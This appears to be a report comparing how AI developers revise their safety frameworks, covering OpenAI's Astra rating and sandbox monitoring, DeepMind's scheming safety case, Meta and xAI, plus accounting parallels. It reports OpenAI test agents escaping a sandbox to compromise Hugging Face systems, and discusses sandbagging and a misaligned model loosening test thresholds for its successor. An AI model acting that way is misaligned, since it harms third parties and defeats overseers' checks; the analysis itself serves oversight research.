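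The caution is welcome, but it changes what "High" means. OpenAI now applies the label to models it has shown to be dangerous and to models it has failed to show are safe. OpenAI noted that some tests can only rule a capability out, so a model that does well on them has not necessarily reached the threshold. As models improve, more of them will do well on these tests, and more High ratings may reflect the tests' limits.

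*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed OpenAI's doubts about Astra the day after the company reached its conclusion. By September, OpenAI had enough evidence to drop the qualifier "cannot rule out". *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

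Replacing a possibly contaminated test, and explaining why, is good practice. The published evidence still falls somewhat short of the threshold's wording, since one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have had evidence it did not publish, or it may have chosen the stricter rating because it was unsure. Either would be reasonable, but the rating would be stronger evidence of Astra's capabilities in the first case.

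### What a Critical rating was supposed to require

For Critical cyber capability, Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

On 7 August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. For two weeks it also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while smaller-scale work continued. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. It released Astra two days later.

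These steps were substantial, but they weren't a complete halt. OpenAI may have considered a halt unnecessary because it had by then specified a Critical standard. Its September post describes the safeguards it thought such a model needed against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard or add it to the framework. But the framework's detailed security controls are for High models, and OpenAI did not map the safeguards in its post to the halt rule, so readers can't tell whether it satisfied the rule, reinterpreted it or set it aside.

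As with xAI's limit on lying, comparing versions of the text would not reveal this problem. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework but had not promised to. Still, that statement was the main assurance that OpenAI would settle the Critical standard in public before needing it.

The September post also lacks a reconciliation that would show how OpenAI weighed Astra's greater capability against its better safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyber-attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of what it was. If a successful request to Astra is more than about five times as dangerous as one to Sol, the risk through this route has still gone up. These figures aren't enough to calculate the total risk, because OpenAI also uses filters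 and account monitoring, and its test requests aren't a sample of real ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. OpenAI runs such evaluations in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to limit what a model can reach.

OpenAI had assumed that the isolation would hold and that it could concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that monitoring had focused on internal use of frontier models and on major reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

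The company's post discloses that monitoring coverage was incomplete, but not that the model that escaped was outside it, or why. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns, in its row for High cyber capability, that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. It also suggests testing models on easier versions of the security controls, to get a warning before the real ones fail. OpenAI therefore already knew that isolation might not hold, which makes the failure harder to excuse as bad luck.

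The incident also casts doubt on how the framework divides High from Critical. For High cyber capability, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI deploys a model internally at large scale. It requires sufficient safeguards against severe harm throughout development only for Critical capability. OpenAI has said that Astra was the first model it rated Critical, so the agents in July were running on models it had rated lower. They caused harm during testing, before most of the framework's safeguards apply. In its August post, OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with capability.

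Most of the changes that followed concern isolation and monitoring:

- **Isolation.** OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and separated risky work from the internet, so that one compromised component should not be enough to give a model unauthorised access. It also began using its own models to test these barriers continuously.
- **Monitoring.** It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended this to all use with tools. Staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false are expected to pause the activity.

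OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The rule also introduces a threshold, "Sol capability or higher", that is not in the framework, and OpenAI did not explain how it decides which models meet it.

According to OpenAI, retrospective testing suggests that the safeguards it used for released models at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but had not applied them where they were needed. Anthropic's classifiers had a similar gap, since they also worked only where they were running. Anthropic could later raise its February risk rating because it had published one, but OpenAI had no published estimate of the risk from its own test environments to revise.

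### The promised rewrite

In the 18 August post, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect more capable models. Constantin describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from December 2023. This description understates the April 2025 revision, which left few of the Beta's commitments unchanged.

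OpenAI gave no date for the new version and does not appear to have published it by the end of November 2026, so there is no new changelog to check for omissions. The April 2025 text remains the latest public version, but the rules OpenAI says it now follows are spread over several posts. For example, the monitoring rule for models at Sol's level does not appear in the framework. Readers of the posts must work out which parts of the framework still describe what OpenAI does.

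Version 2 has weak rules for its own revision. OpenAI promised to "review and potentially update" it at least once a year, which made a review due by April 2026, but a private review that changed nothing would meet that promise. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise a changelog for later versions. If it does publish one, the most useful entries would cover the halt rule for Critical models and the safeguards required while a High model is still in testing, since OpenAI's practice on both has visibly changed.

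### The Frontier Governance Framework and safety cases

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the new AI laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach. The new framework's Tier 2 and Tier 3 cyber thresholds closely follow High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but its definition of serious harm is much broader. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's definition refers to thousands of deaths.

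Having two frameworks makes revisions harder to follow. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and a related risk, harmful manipulation, appeared in the governance framework a year later. Someone tracking only one of the documents would see either a risk removed or a new one added. The governance framework has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

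The governance framework has a chapter on managing changes to it, with sections on updates, approval and assessment, and OpenAI says it will update the document as its processes and the law change. Another passage may be more useful for risk estimates. Before accepting a model's risk, OpenAI records its justification and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification may no longer hold. If a developer had listed the test environment losing its isolation as one of those conditions, it would know at once which conclusions to revisit after an incident like July's. The passage commits OpenAI to documenting these conditions but not to publishing them.

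By November OpenAI had gone further and introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among OpenAI's new processes, alongside a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access.

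OpenAI also stated its changed assumption more directly than it had in August. It wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Because OpenAI gave these reasons, readers can ask whether they still apply if it relaxes the rule. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the Astra release also disclosed lower confidence in monitoring that model's written reasoning.

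The reviews give OpenAI fixed points at which to revisit a safety case. Reviews alone would not catch an assumption that fails partway through a stage, as the assumption of isolation did in July, although continuous testing of the sandboxes should help. Outsiders would need to see the safety cases, or at least a list of their assumptions, to know which assumptions had changed between reviews.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed something similar for the whole industry. InfoCom reports that they want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set limit. The limits could be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows. But confidence could grow because of better evidence or because of a more optimistic assumption,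 and readers couldn't tell which from the revised limit alone.

They prefer to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from its internal code.

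## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, unlike OpenAI, all reissued their safety frameworks in 2026, but they account for the changes differently. DeepMind describes its changes in a short announcement or list. Meta's latest version includes a changelog, but Meta had earlier replaced its framework with different text under the same version number. xAI has revised its framework four times without explaining any of the changes. METR found that all twelve developers' frameworks, including these three, contain a policy on updates, so having such a policy evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer will explain its changes.

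In late July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1, from April, as its latest. Zhu's September collection contains nothing newer from DeepMind. The latest texts it includes from the other two companies are Meta's version 2, from April 2026, and xAI's text of 30 June 2026.

### "Sharpened" definitions at Google DeepMind

DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless DeepMind adds safeguards. One covers models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0 (February 2025), a model reaches this level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 (September 2025) requires that the model "has been used" in this way and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

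DeepMind removed the figure, the years and the word "can". Without the years, the rate used for comparison can rise over time. Suppose AI tools raised the rate of AI progress on some index from 10 points a year in 2020–2024 to 16 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The latest rate is more than double the 2020–2024 rate, so under the old wording the model appears to have reached the threshold. If "historical rates" include 2025, DeepMind could argue that a rise from 16 to 22 isn't substantial. Without "can", a model that could double the pace of research counts only once someone has used it to do so.

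Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. Most readers would expect a sharper threshold to be more precise, but this one became less precise. The word isn't false, because a definition can also be sharpened by making it cover fewer cases. DeepMind may have found the doubling impossible to measure, as Anthropic nearly admitted about its own threshold for automated research. Unlike Anthropic, DeepMind didn't tell readers which way it had moved its threshold or why.

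Zhu codes the change as a partially announced weakening, mainly because it removed the "2x" figure. This seems to conflict with the study's rule that dropping an example introduced by "e.g." is not material. However, "2x" was the only guide to what "substantially" meant, and removing the word "can" would probably make the change material anyway.

Zhu also quotes an unnamed company's promise that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming", which became "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company is almost certainly DeepMind, because the neighbouring examples come from the same revision of its framework, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) still states that safety cases "may be updated" after monitoring of released models. Material updates must go to an internal review, but DeepMind decides whether to update a safety case at all, so evidence that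 contradicts one doesn't oblige anyone to revise it.

The 2025 revision also changed what DeepMind can count as evidence of low risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) lets the company conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Zhu found no such provision in version 2.0, and Flynn and colleagues don't mention it in the announcement. DeepMind could therefore lower its risk estimate for a Gemini model because a competitor had released a similar one with few safeguards. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly when it formally adjusts its safeguards for this reason, but DeepMind's framework includes no such promise.

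### What the list for version 3.1 covers

DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It introduced "tracked" capability levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. It also raised the level of security it recommends for models with dangerous biological, cyber or manipulation capabilities, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin.

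DeepMind explained the revision in a six-item list at the back of the document. It also added a short note to the September 2025 announcement, repeating two of the six items, but issued no separate press release. By Zhu's count, DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten commitments it strengthened and none of the six it weakened.

One item on the list reads "Included more detail on our risk management process". A comparison of the two texts shows that the extra detail includes changes to the rules:

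- **When to reassess a model.** Under version 3.0, DeepMind would carry out a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, DeepMind must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.
- **Trusted testers.** A new footnote lets DeepMind skip the capability assessment for small releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if an internal body considers the risk acceptable.
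- **Internal use.** For models that reach the research thresholds, version 3.0 required safeguards for "large scale" internal deployment. Version 3.1 requires them for "high-risk" internal deployment.
- **Conditions for accepting risk.** Version 3.0 introduced its conditions with "if, for example". Version 3.1 has only "if", so what had been examples are now requirements.

The first change matters most for keeping a risk estimate up to date, because DeepMind now has to judge whether its old reasoning still holds before it runs the full assessment that would test it. It can run lighter tests first, and version 3.0 already let it skip steps if an earlier assessment was still appropriate, so its practice may not have changed much. The change on internal use seems sensible. A small team that uses a model to build security systems is now covered, while a company-wide release for routine office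 work might not be. DeepMind didn't advertise the last change either, though it is an improvement.

### DeepMind's safety case on scheming

In May 2025, DeepMind researchers published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to show that the model had good goals. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if its goals were bad. In symbols, let *H* be severe harm, *S* the stealth of a top human and *A* basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment:

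$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The first statement is that a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind based it on published research and its own analysis of threats. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, which DeepMind supported with tests. The conclusion would still hold if a later model gained situational awareness but lacked stealth. But if the first statement is false, the argument fails regardless of the test results.

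*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. Reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a claim, and the developer has to resolve them until no credible doubt could change the conclusion. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and making its structure unusually explicit, but concluded that it had important gaps for a decision of this kind.

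Their most serious objection is to the first statement. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as a top human to succeed. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy rather than evidence. They give two counterexamples in which ordinary checks failed and access to an important system was enough to cause serious damage without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

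The CrowdStrike example is strong. Knight Capital is weaker, because its loss was below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm that the reviewers chose after DeepMind left the term undefined. DeepMind's top-level claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, and the reviewers understood that breadth to be deliberate. This weakens a reply DeepMind could make, that both cases were accidents whereas its paper is about scheming.

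The reviewers also doubted how much the tests show. They asked how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it:

$$\frac{P(\text{test results} \mid \text{model lacks the ability})}{P(\text{test results} \mid \text{model has the ability})}$$

A model might hide an ability by deliberately failing the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If a capable model would do this reliably, failure is about equally likely whether or not the model has the ability, so the ratio is close to 1 and the tests provide almost no evidence. Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in actual use.

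### What would have to be reissued

Barrett and colleagues brought out the assumptions in the table. The consequences follow from the structure of DeepMind's argument.

| Assumption | What DeepMind would have to redo if it were false |
|---|---|
| Severe harm requires a top human's stealth | The whole argument, for every model that relies on it |
| Severe harm requires situational awareness | The half of the argument about awareness; the case could still rest on stealth |
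| Oversight works as well on AI as on employees | The level of stealth that counts as dangerous, then the verdict on each stealth test |
| The model was not sandbagging | The test results, and the statements in the model card that rely on them |
| The model has no more ability in use, with tools and memory, than in the tests | The tests, repeated on the system that people actually use |
| The result also covers immediate successors for four months | Separate assessments of any models that relied on the earlier result |

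The third assumption could fail gradually. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people can review, and copies of a model may all make the same mistake. A reviewer who was effective when a model wrote a tenth of the code may not be effective once the model writes most of it, even if the oversight rules stay the same.

The reviewers also describe how one model could undermine the safety case for the next. A misaligned model that helps write DeepMind's monitoring or testing software could slightly loosen a scoring threshold, so that a more capable successor passes a test it should have failed. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate but rising. If DeepMind found such a change, it would have to recheck every result the software had produced since the change, including those for well-behaved models.

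DeepMind's four-month limit on the case is unusual and useful, but Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind did not tie it to anything measurable. They prefer set triggers, such as a jump in capability or a change in how people use the model. The case relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but DeepMind has commercial reasons to build that ability because it makes a model more useful. The four-month limit also leaves little time for outside review. At the reviewers' pace, three of the four months would pass before DeepMind received any findings, and their paper is dated April 2026, eleven months after DeepMind published the safety case.

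The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. If it was only research, the reviewers held it to a stricter standard than it was written for. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the review's main text reports no comments from it. DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework six days before the date on the review, so it isn't a reply, but parts of it concern the same points. The reviewers had been unable to tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Version 3.1 defines it as release to Google employees, but still gives no scale for severe harm.

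Version 3.1 also changes what happens when a model acquires the abilities that it lacks according to the safety case. Stealth and situational awareness now have a tracked level, where DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining risk but doesn't have to write a safety case. DeepMind can accept the risk if it judges a model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The 2025 argument was designed to avoid relying on such a judgement. DeepMind could therefore call the risk acceptable both before and after a model reached this level, although its reason had changed from the model's abilities to its propensities. Readers might not learn of this change, because the framework does not commit DeepMind to publishing these assessments.

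### Meta's two texts with one version number

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and replaced the file the following month without changing the version number. Zhu found that the new file omitted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers. After the change, the framework no longer covered a Meta model that equalled the best existing models but did not exceed them.

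Meta also changed its rule on when it would refuse to release a model. The rule had applied to models that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", but the revised version refers to "a threat scenario" instead. A model that helped someone cause a catastrophe by a route missing from Meta's scenarios would have met the old condition but might not meet the new one. Meta made both changes among routine edits, such as converting the spelling to American English, which made them harder to spot.

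Seven of the twelve developers have replaced a file, which isn't suspicious in itself. DeepMind handled one replacement well in March 2025, when it corrected a link and added a page to the document to record the correction. Magic, a company that builds AI for coding, had a policy that set a trigger at 50% on a coding test and justified that figure with the scores of existing models. In July 2024, Magic replaced those scores with the scores of newer models and left the trigger at 50%. Zhu counts the change as immaterial because the commitment is the same, but the two files give different evidence for choosing 50%, with no indication that the evidence changed.

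Meta was much more open about version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, and announced the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". That wording may make the change sound larger than it was. Under the old text, Meta also had to reduce the risk of a high-risk model to moderate, and presumably it could then have released the model. The new text allows external release only with "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta gave up the clear default of not releasing high-risk models, but set a more demanding standard of evidence for releasing one. Zhu codes the change as weaker in one respect and stronger in another.

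Zhu found that Meta did not fully announce 54 of the 81 material changes in this revision, but the study's counts imply that 42 of those were new commitments, six were weakened commitments and six were strengthened ones. The changelog had only seven items and left out a great deal, but it was not skewed towards good news about existing commitments.

### Four unexplained revisions at xAI

Zhu counted 43 commitments that xAI weakened, removed or relocated across its four revisions, 23 that it strengthened and 22 that it added. xAI did not explain any of these changes, even the 45 that would have reflected well on it, so it is less likely that it stayed silent only to hide bad news. The effect on readers is the same whatever the motive.

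Two days after publishing the August 2025 version, xAI replaced the file. The only change was the removal of "AISI", an abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations that xAI said had helped identify topics for its biological-weapons filter to cover. Zhu does not count this as material because no commitment changed. Yet a reader might have trusted the filter more because a government body had helped with it. xAI may have been correcting a mistake, or the institute may have asked not to be named, and how far to trust the filter depends partly on which explanation is right.

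The clearest loss came in June 2026, when xAI removed the numerical limit from its criterion for accepting the risk of deployment. The criterion had been a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of how often a model lies, and xAI had planned to add limits based on other tests. Zhu found that xAI had replaced the numerical limit with a general statement that it decides whether each systemic risk is acceptable by applying acceptance criteria with a margin of security.

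xAI may have had good reasons. The limit was lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed, and a single test of honesty reveals little about most catastrophic risks. "Systemic risk" is also the term used in European AI law, so xAI may have been rewriting the document to suit regulators. But outsiders could check the old limit by running the test. That is how Gallagher could point out in 2025 that xAI had released a model that exceeded it. Nobody outside the company can make the same check against a margin of security whose size xAI has not stated.

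## Financial reporting rules and JPMorgan's 2012 risk model

Public companies also revise their figures often, but accounting standards govern how they explain the revisions. A company must classify each revision as a change in policy, a change in estimate or the correction of an error, and the classification determines whether it recalculates its old figures and what it must tell investors. Companies in much of the world follow *International Accounting Standard 8 Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors* (IAS 8), issued by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The American equivalent, Topic 250 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 250), treats the three cases in much the same way.

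### Policies, estimates and errors

An accounting policy is a principle, convention or practice that a company follows when preparing its accounts, such as how it assigns costs to identical items in stock. An accounting estimate is an amount of money that the company can't observe directly, such as the amount its customers will fail to repay. The company produces the estimate by applying a technique to inputs, and usually has to make assumptions about both.

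Under IAS 8, a company may voluntarily change an accounting policy only if the new one gives reliable and more relevant information. It then recalculates its earlier figures as if it had always used the new policy, so that readers can compare one year with another. It also has to explain why the new policy is better and state how much the change affected each line of the accounts in the current year and every earlier year shown.

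A company changes an estimate when circumstances change or it learns something new. The old figure was reasonable when it was published, so the company does not restate its past accounts and uses the new estimate from then on. It must disclose the nature of the change and its monetary effect on the current year and later years. If it can't work out the effect on later years, it must say so.

An error is a misstatement or omission caused by a company misusing, or failing to use, reliable information that was available at the time and that it could reasonably have obtained. Arithmetic mistakes, misread facts and fraud all count. The company restates the earlier figures as if the error had never happened, and discloses what went wrong and the size of the correction for each year. It can't include the correction in the current year's profit, where readers might mistake it for a result of ordinary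 business.

Whether a revision is a changed estimate or the correction of an error therefore depends on what the company could have known, not on how wrong the figure was. A company that sets aside $10 million for a lawsuit and eventually pays $50 million has not necessarily made an error. *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections*, a guide to the American rules by the accounting firm BDO, advises companies to look at the nature and timing of the information behind a change. If a company adds data to its estimate of bad loans because it accidentally left them out the first time, it is correcting an error, even though adding data looks like a routine update.

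When it is hard to tell whether a change is one of policy or estimate, IAS 8 requires the company to treat it as a change of estimate. The company then doesn't have to recalculate earlier years, so readers lose some comparability. However, a change in the basis of measurement always counts as a change of policy. A new technique for reaching the same kind of figure is a change of estimate unless it corrects an error.

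American rules require more when a company changes an estimate by adopting a new method, such as a new way of spreading an asset's cost over its life. As with any other change in an estimate, the company applies it only to current and later years and leaves earlier figures as they were. But according to BDO, the company may make the change only if the new method is preferable. PwC, another accounting firm, notes that the company must also make the disclosures required for a change in accounting principle, the American term for a policy. These disclosures include the reasons for the new method.

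Deloitte's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* summarises the American requirement that companies apply a new accounting principle to earlier years unless doing so is impracticable. IAS 8 has a similar exception that also covers errors. Applying a change to earlier years may be impracticable because the company never collected the data it would need, or because the recalculation would require guesses about what its managers intended years ago. IAS 8 then requires the company to explain the obstacle and state the date from which it has applied the change.

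### One machine, three treatments

Suppose a company buys a machine for 100 and expects it to last five years and then be worth nothing. The company spreads the cost evenly, recording an expense (depreciation) of 20 a year, so after two years the machine's value in the accounts is 60. The company then concludes that the machine will last ten years in total.

If this is a change of estimate, the company spreads the remaining 60 over the remaining eight years:

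$$\frac{100 - (2 \times 20)}{10 - 2} = 7.5 \text{ a year}$$

If it is an error, perhaps because the company misread the manufacturer's specifications, the expense should have been 10 a year from the start. The company restates the first two years and shows the machine at 80.

| Treatment | Expense in years 1 and 2, each | Value after year 2 | Expense in year 3 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
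| No change | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 a year to year 5, then nothing |
| Changed estimate | 20 | 60 | 7.5 | 7.5 a year to year 10 |
| Changed policy (hypothetical) | 10, recalculated | 80 | 10 | 10 a year to year 10 |
| Error | 10, restated | 80 | 10 | 10 a year to year 10 |

The policy row is hypothetical because both sets of rules treat an asset's useful life as an estimate. Its recalculated figures are the same as those in the error row, so a reader needs the written explanation to tell whether the company adopted a different convention or got its facts wrong.

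The total expense is 100 in every row, but the timing and the incentives differ. If the company calls the change an estimate rather than an error, its profit is 2.5 higher in each of the next eight years, because the extra 20 it charged in the first two years stays in the old accounts, leaving less to charge in later years. The company also avoids admitting a mistake.

The incentive can reverse. If the company had first assumed ten years and then cut the life to five, a change of estimate would leave 80 to spread over three years, or about 26.7 a year, compared with 20 a year after a restatement. Managers who cared only about future profits would prefer the revision to count as an error. But they would have to explain the error to shareholders, which would probably deter most of them.

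For a change of estimate, the year 3 disclosure would state that the company had extended the machine's life from five years to ten and that this had raised profit by 12.5. An investor could subtract the 12.5 to calculate what profit would have been under the old assumption. The developer in the invented reconciliation gave its readers no such figure, though its total held steady only because of an untested filter.

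### Waste Management's garbage trucks

A company can also classify a change correctly and still mislead people, if it has no basis for the new estimate and doesn't disclose the change. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the disclosure rules for listed companies, accused six former executives of Waste Management of doing this for years. Waste Management was then the world's largest waste services company. The claims in the SEC's *Complaint*, filed in 2002, are allegations, but the company had already admitted in 1998 that it had overstated its profits.

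Waste Management owned about $6 billion of trucks, containers and equipment in the United States and Canada, so small changes in how long it assumed they would last had a large effect on its profits. Its operating units assumed that a truck would last eight years and then be worth nothing. When headquarters combined the units' accounts, it replaced these assumptions with its own, which in 1993 were a life of 12 years and a resale value of $30,000. For a truck that cost $150,000, this would lower yearly depreciation from $18,750 to $10,000.

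According to the SEC, management changed the assumed life or resale value of some class of equipment every year from 1988 to 1996, and each year the net effect was to reduce expenses. It made most of the changes late in the year and applied them retroactively from January, so the last quarter received a full year's benefit. It never disclosed the changes or their effect, although accounting rules required it to.

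Any one of these changes might have been reasonable, since trucks may well last longer than a company first expects. Nine years of changes in the same direction would have been much harder to defend, and yearly disclosure would have let investors see the pattern. In May 1992 the auditor, Arthur Andersen, pointed out that the company had made such an adjustment in each of the previous five years, and recommended a single thorough study of how long the equipment lasted.

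Management rejected the advice. In March 1994, six months after the company doubled its estimate of the trucks' resale value, the chief financial officer had an employee write a page and a half to justify the $30,000 figure. When a proper study contradicted the company's figures in January 1996, he stopped the research and, the SEC alleges, ordered every copy of the results destroyed.

The complaint also describes how management refused each year to make the adjustments that Arthur Andersen had calculated to correct the accounts. They then secretly agreed that the company would write off the accumulated errors over up to ten years and change its practices only in future periods, but the company did not keep to the agreement. In effect, the agreement gave known errors the forward-looking treatment that the rules reserve for new estimates.

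It also used one-off gains, such as those from selling assets, to cancel out about $490 million in unrelated expenses and old misstatements.

In February 1998, under new management, the company announced the largest restatement in history at that time. It had overstated its pre-tax profits by about $1.7 billion, and the useful lives it assigned to trucks and equipment were only one cause. The after-tax figures were as follows.

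| Period | Originally reported ($ million) | Restated ($ million) | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 850.0 | 739.7 | 15% |
| 1993 | 452.8 | 288.7 | 57% |
| 1994 | 784.4 | 627.5 | 25% |
| 1995 | 603.9 | 340.1 | 78% |
| 1996 | 192.1 | −39.3 | over 100% |
| First nine months of 1997 | 417.6 | 236.7 | 76% |

The table is useful because it shows that the restatement changed more than the size of the reported profits. The original figures show a profitable company with a bad year in 1996, but the restated figures show a loss that year. Investors who had relied on the original figures lost more than $6 billion when the share price fell from $35 to $22.

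### Restatements that attract less attention

A company that accepts it has made an accounting error still has some choice over how prominently to correct it. In the United States, if the error was material to the earlier accounts, the company must reissue them and promptly announce that nobody should rely on the old versions. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. If the error was too small to matter in the earlier accounts, but correcting it or leaving it would distort the current ones, the company may instead make a "little r" restatement, which revises the old figures where they appear for comparison in its next report. The company must disclose the error in both cases, but a little r restatement is much easier to overlook.

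*Assessing Materiality* (Munter, 2022), a statement from the SEC's chief accountant's office, reported that "little r" restatements grew from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. The total number of restatements fell every year from 2013 to 2020. Some people therefore attribute the trend to better internal controls and audits, which would leave fewer large errors to correct.

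Munter was not fully persuaded, because his staff had seen materiality analyses that appeared biased towards finding an error immaterial. Companies have strong reasons to want that result, since a Big R restatement can lower the share price, lead to lawsuits and force executives to pay back bonuses. Fewer large errors and more generous labelling would both raise the little r share, so the percentages can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

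A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it had significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Munter lists several arguments that the staff found unconvincing. Some companies argued that investors don't use the part of the accounts that was wrong. Others said that their competitors had made the same mistake, or that their own was unintentional. Companies also often argued that one error didn't matter because another offset it. Munter says a company must first judge each error separately, and only then consider their combined effect.

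His statement has no legal force and gives no count of biased analyses. It does show that even when an error is clearly defined, people can still dispute whether it was large enough to matter, and the company that made the error is the first to judge that.

### JPMorgan's new model

Banks publish estimates of risk as well as profit, and the risk estimates are closer to what AI developers publish. The most common is value at risk, or VaR, the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $67 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. The figure comes from a model, so a bank can lower it by changing the model, without selling anything.

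JPMorgan Chase changed how it modeled risk in January 2012. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on that position. In March 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page bipartisan staff report on the losses, much of which deals with how the bank measured the risk.

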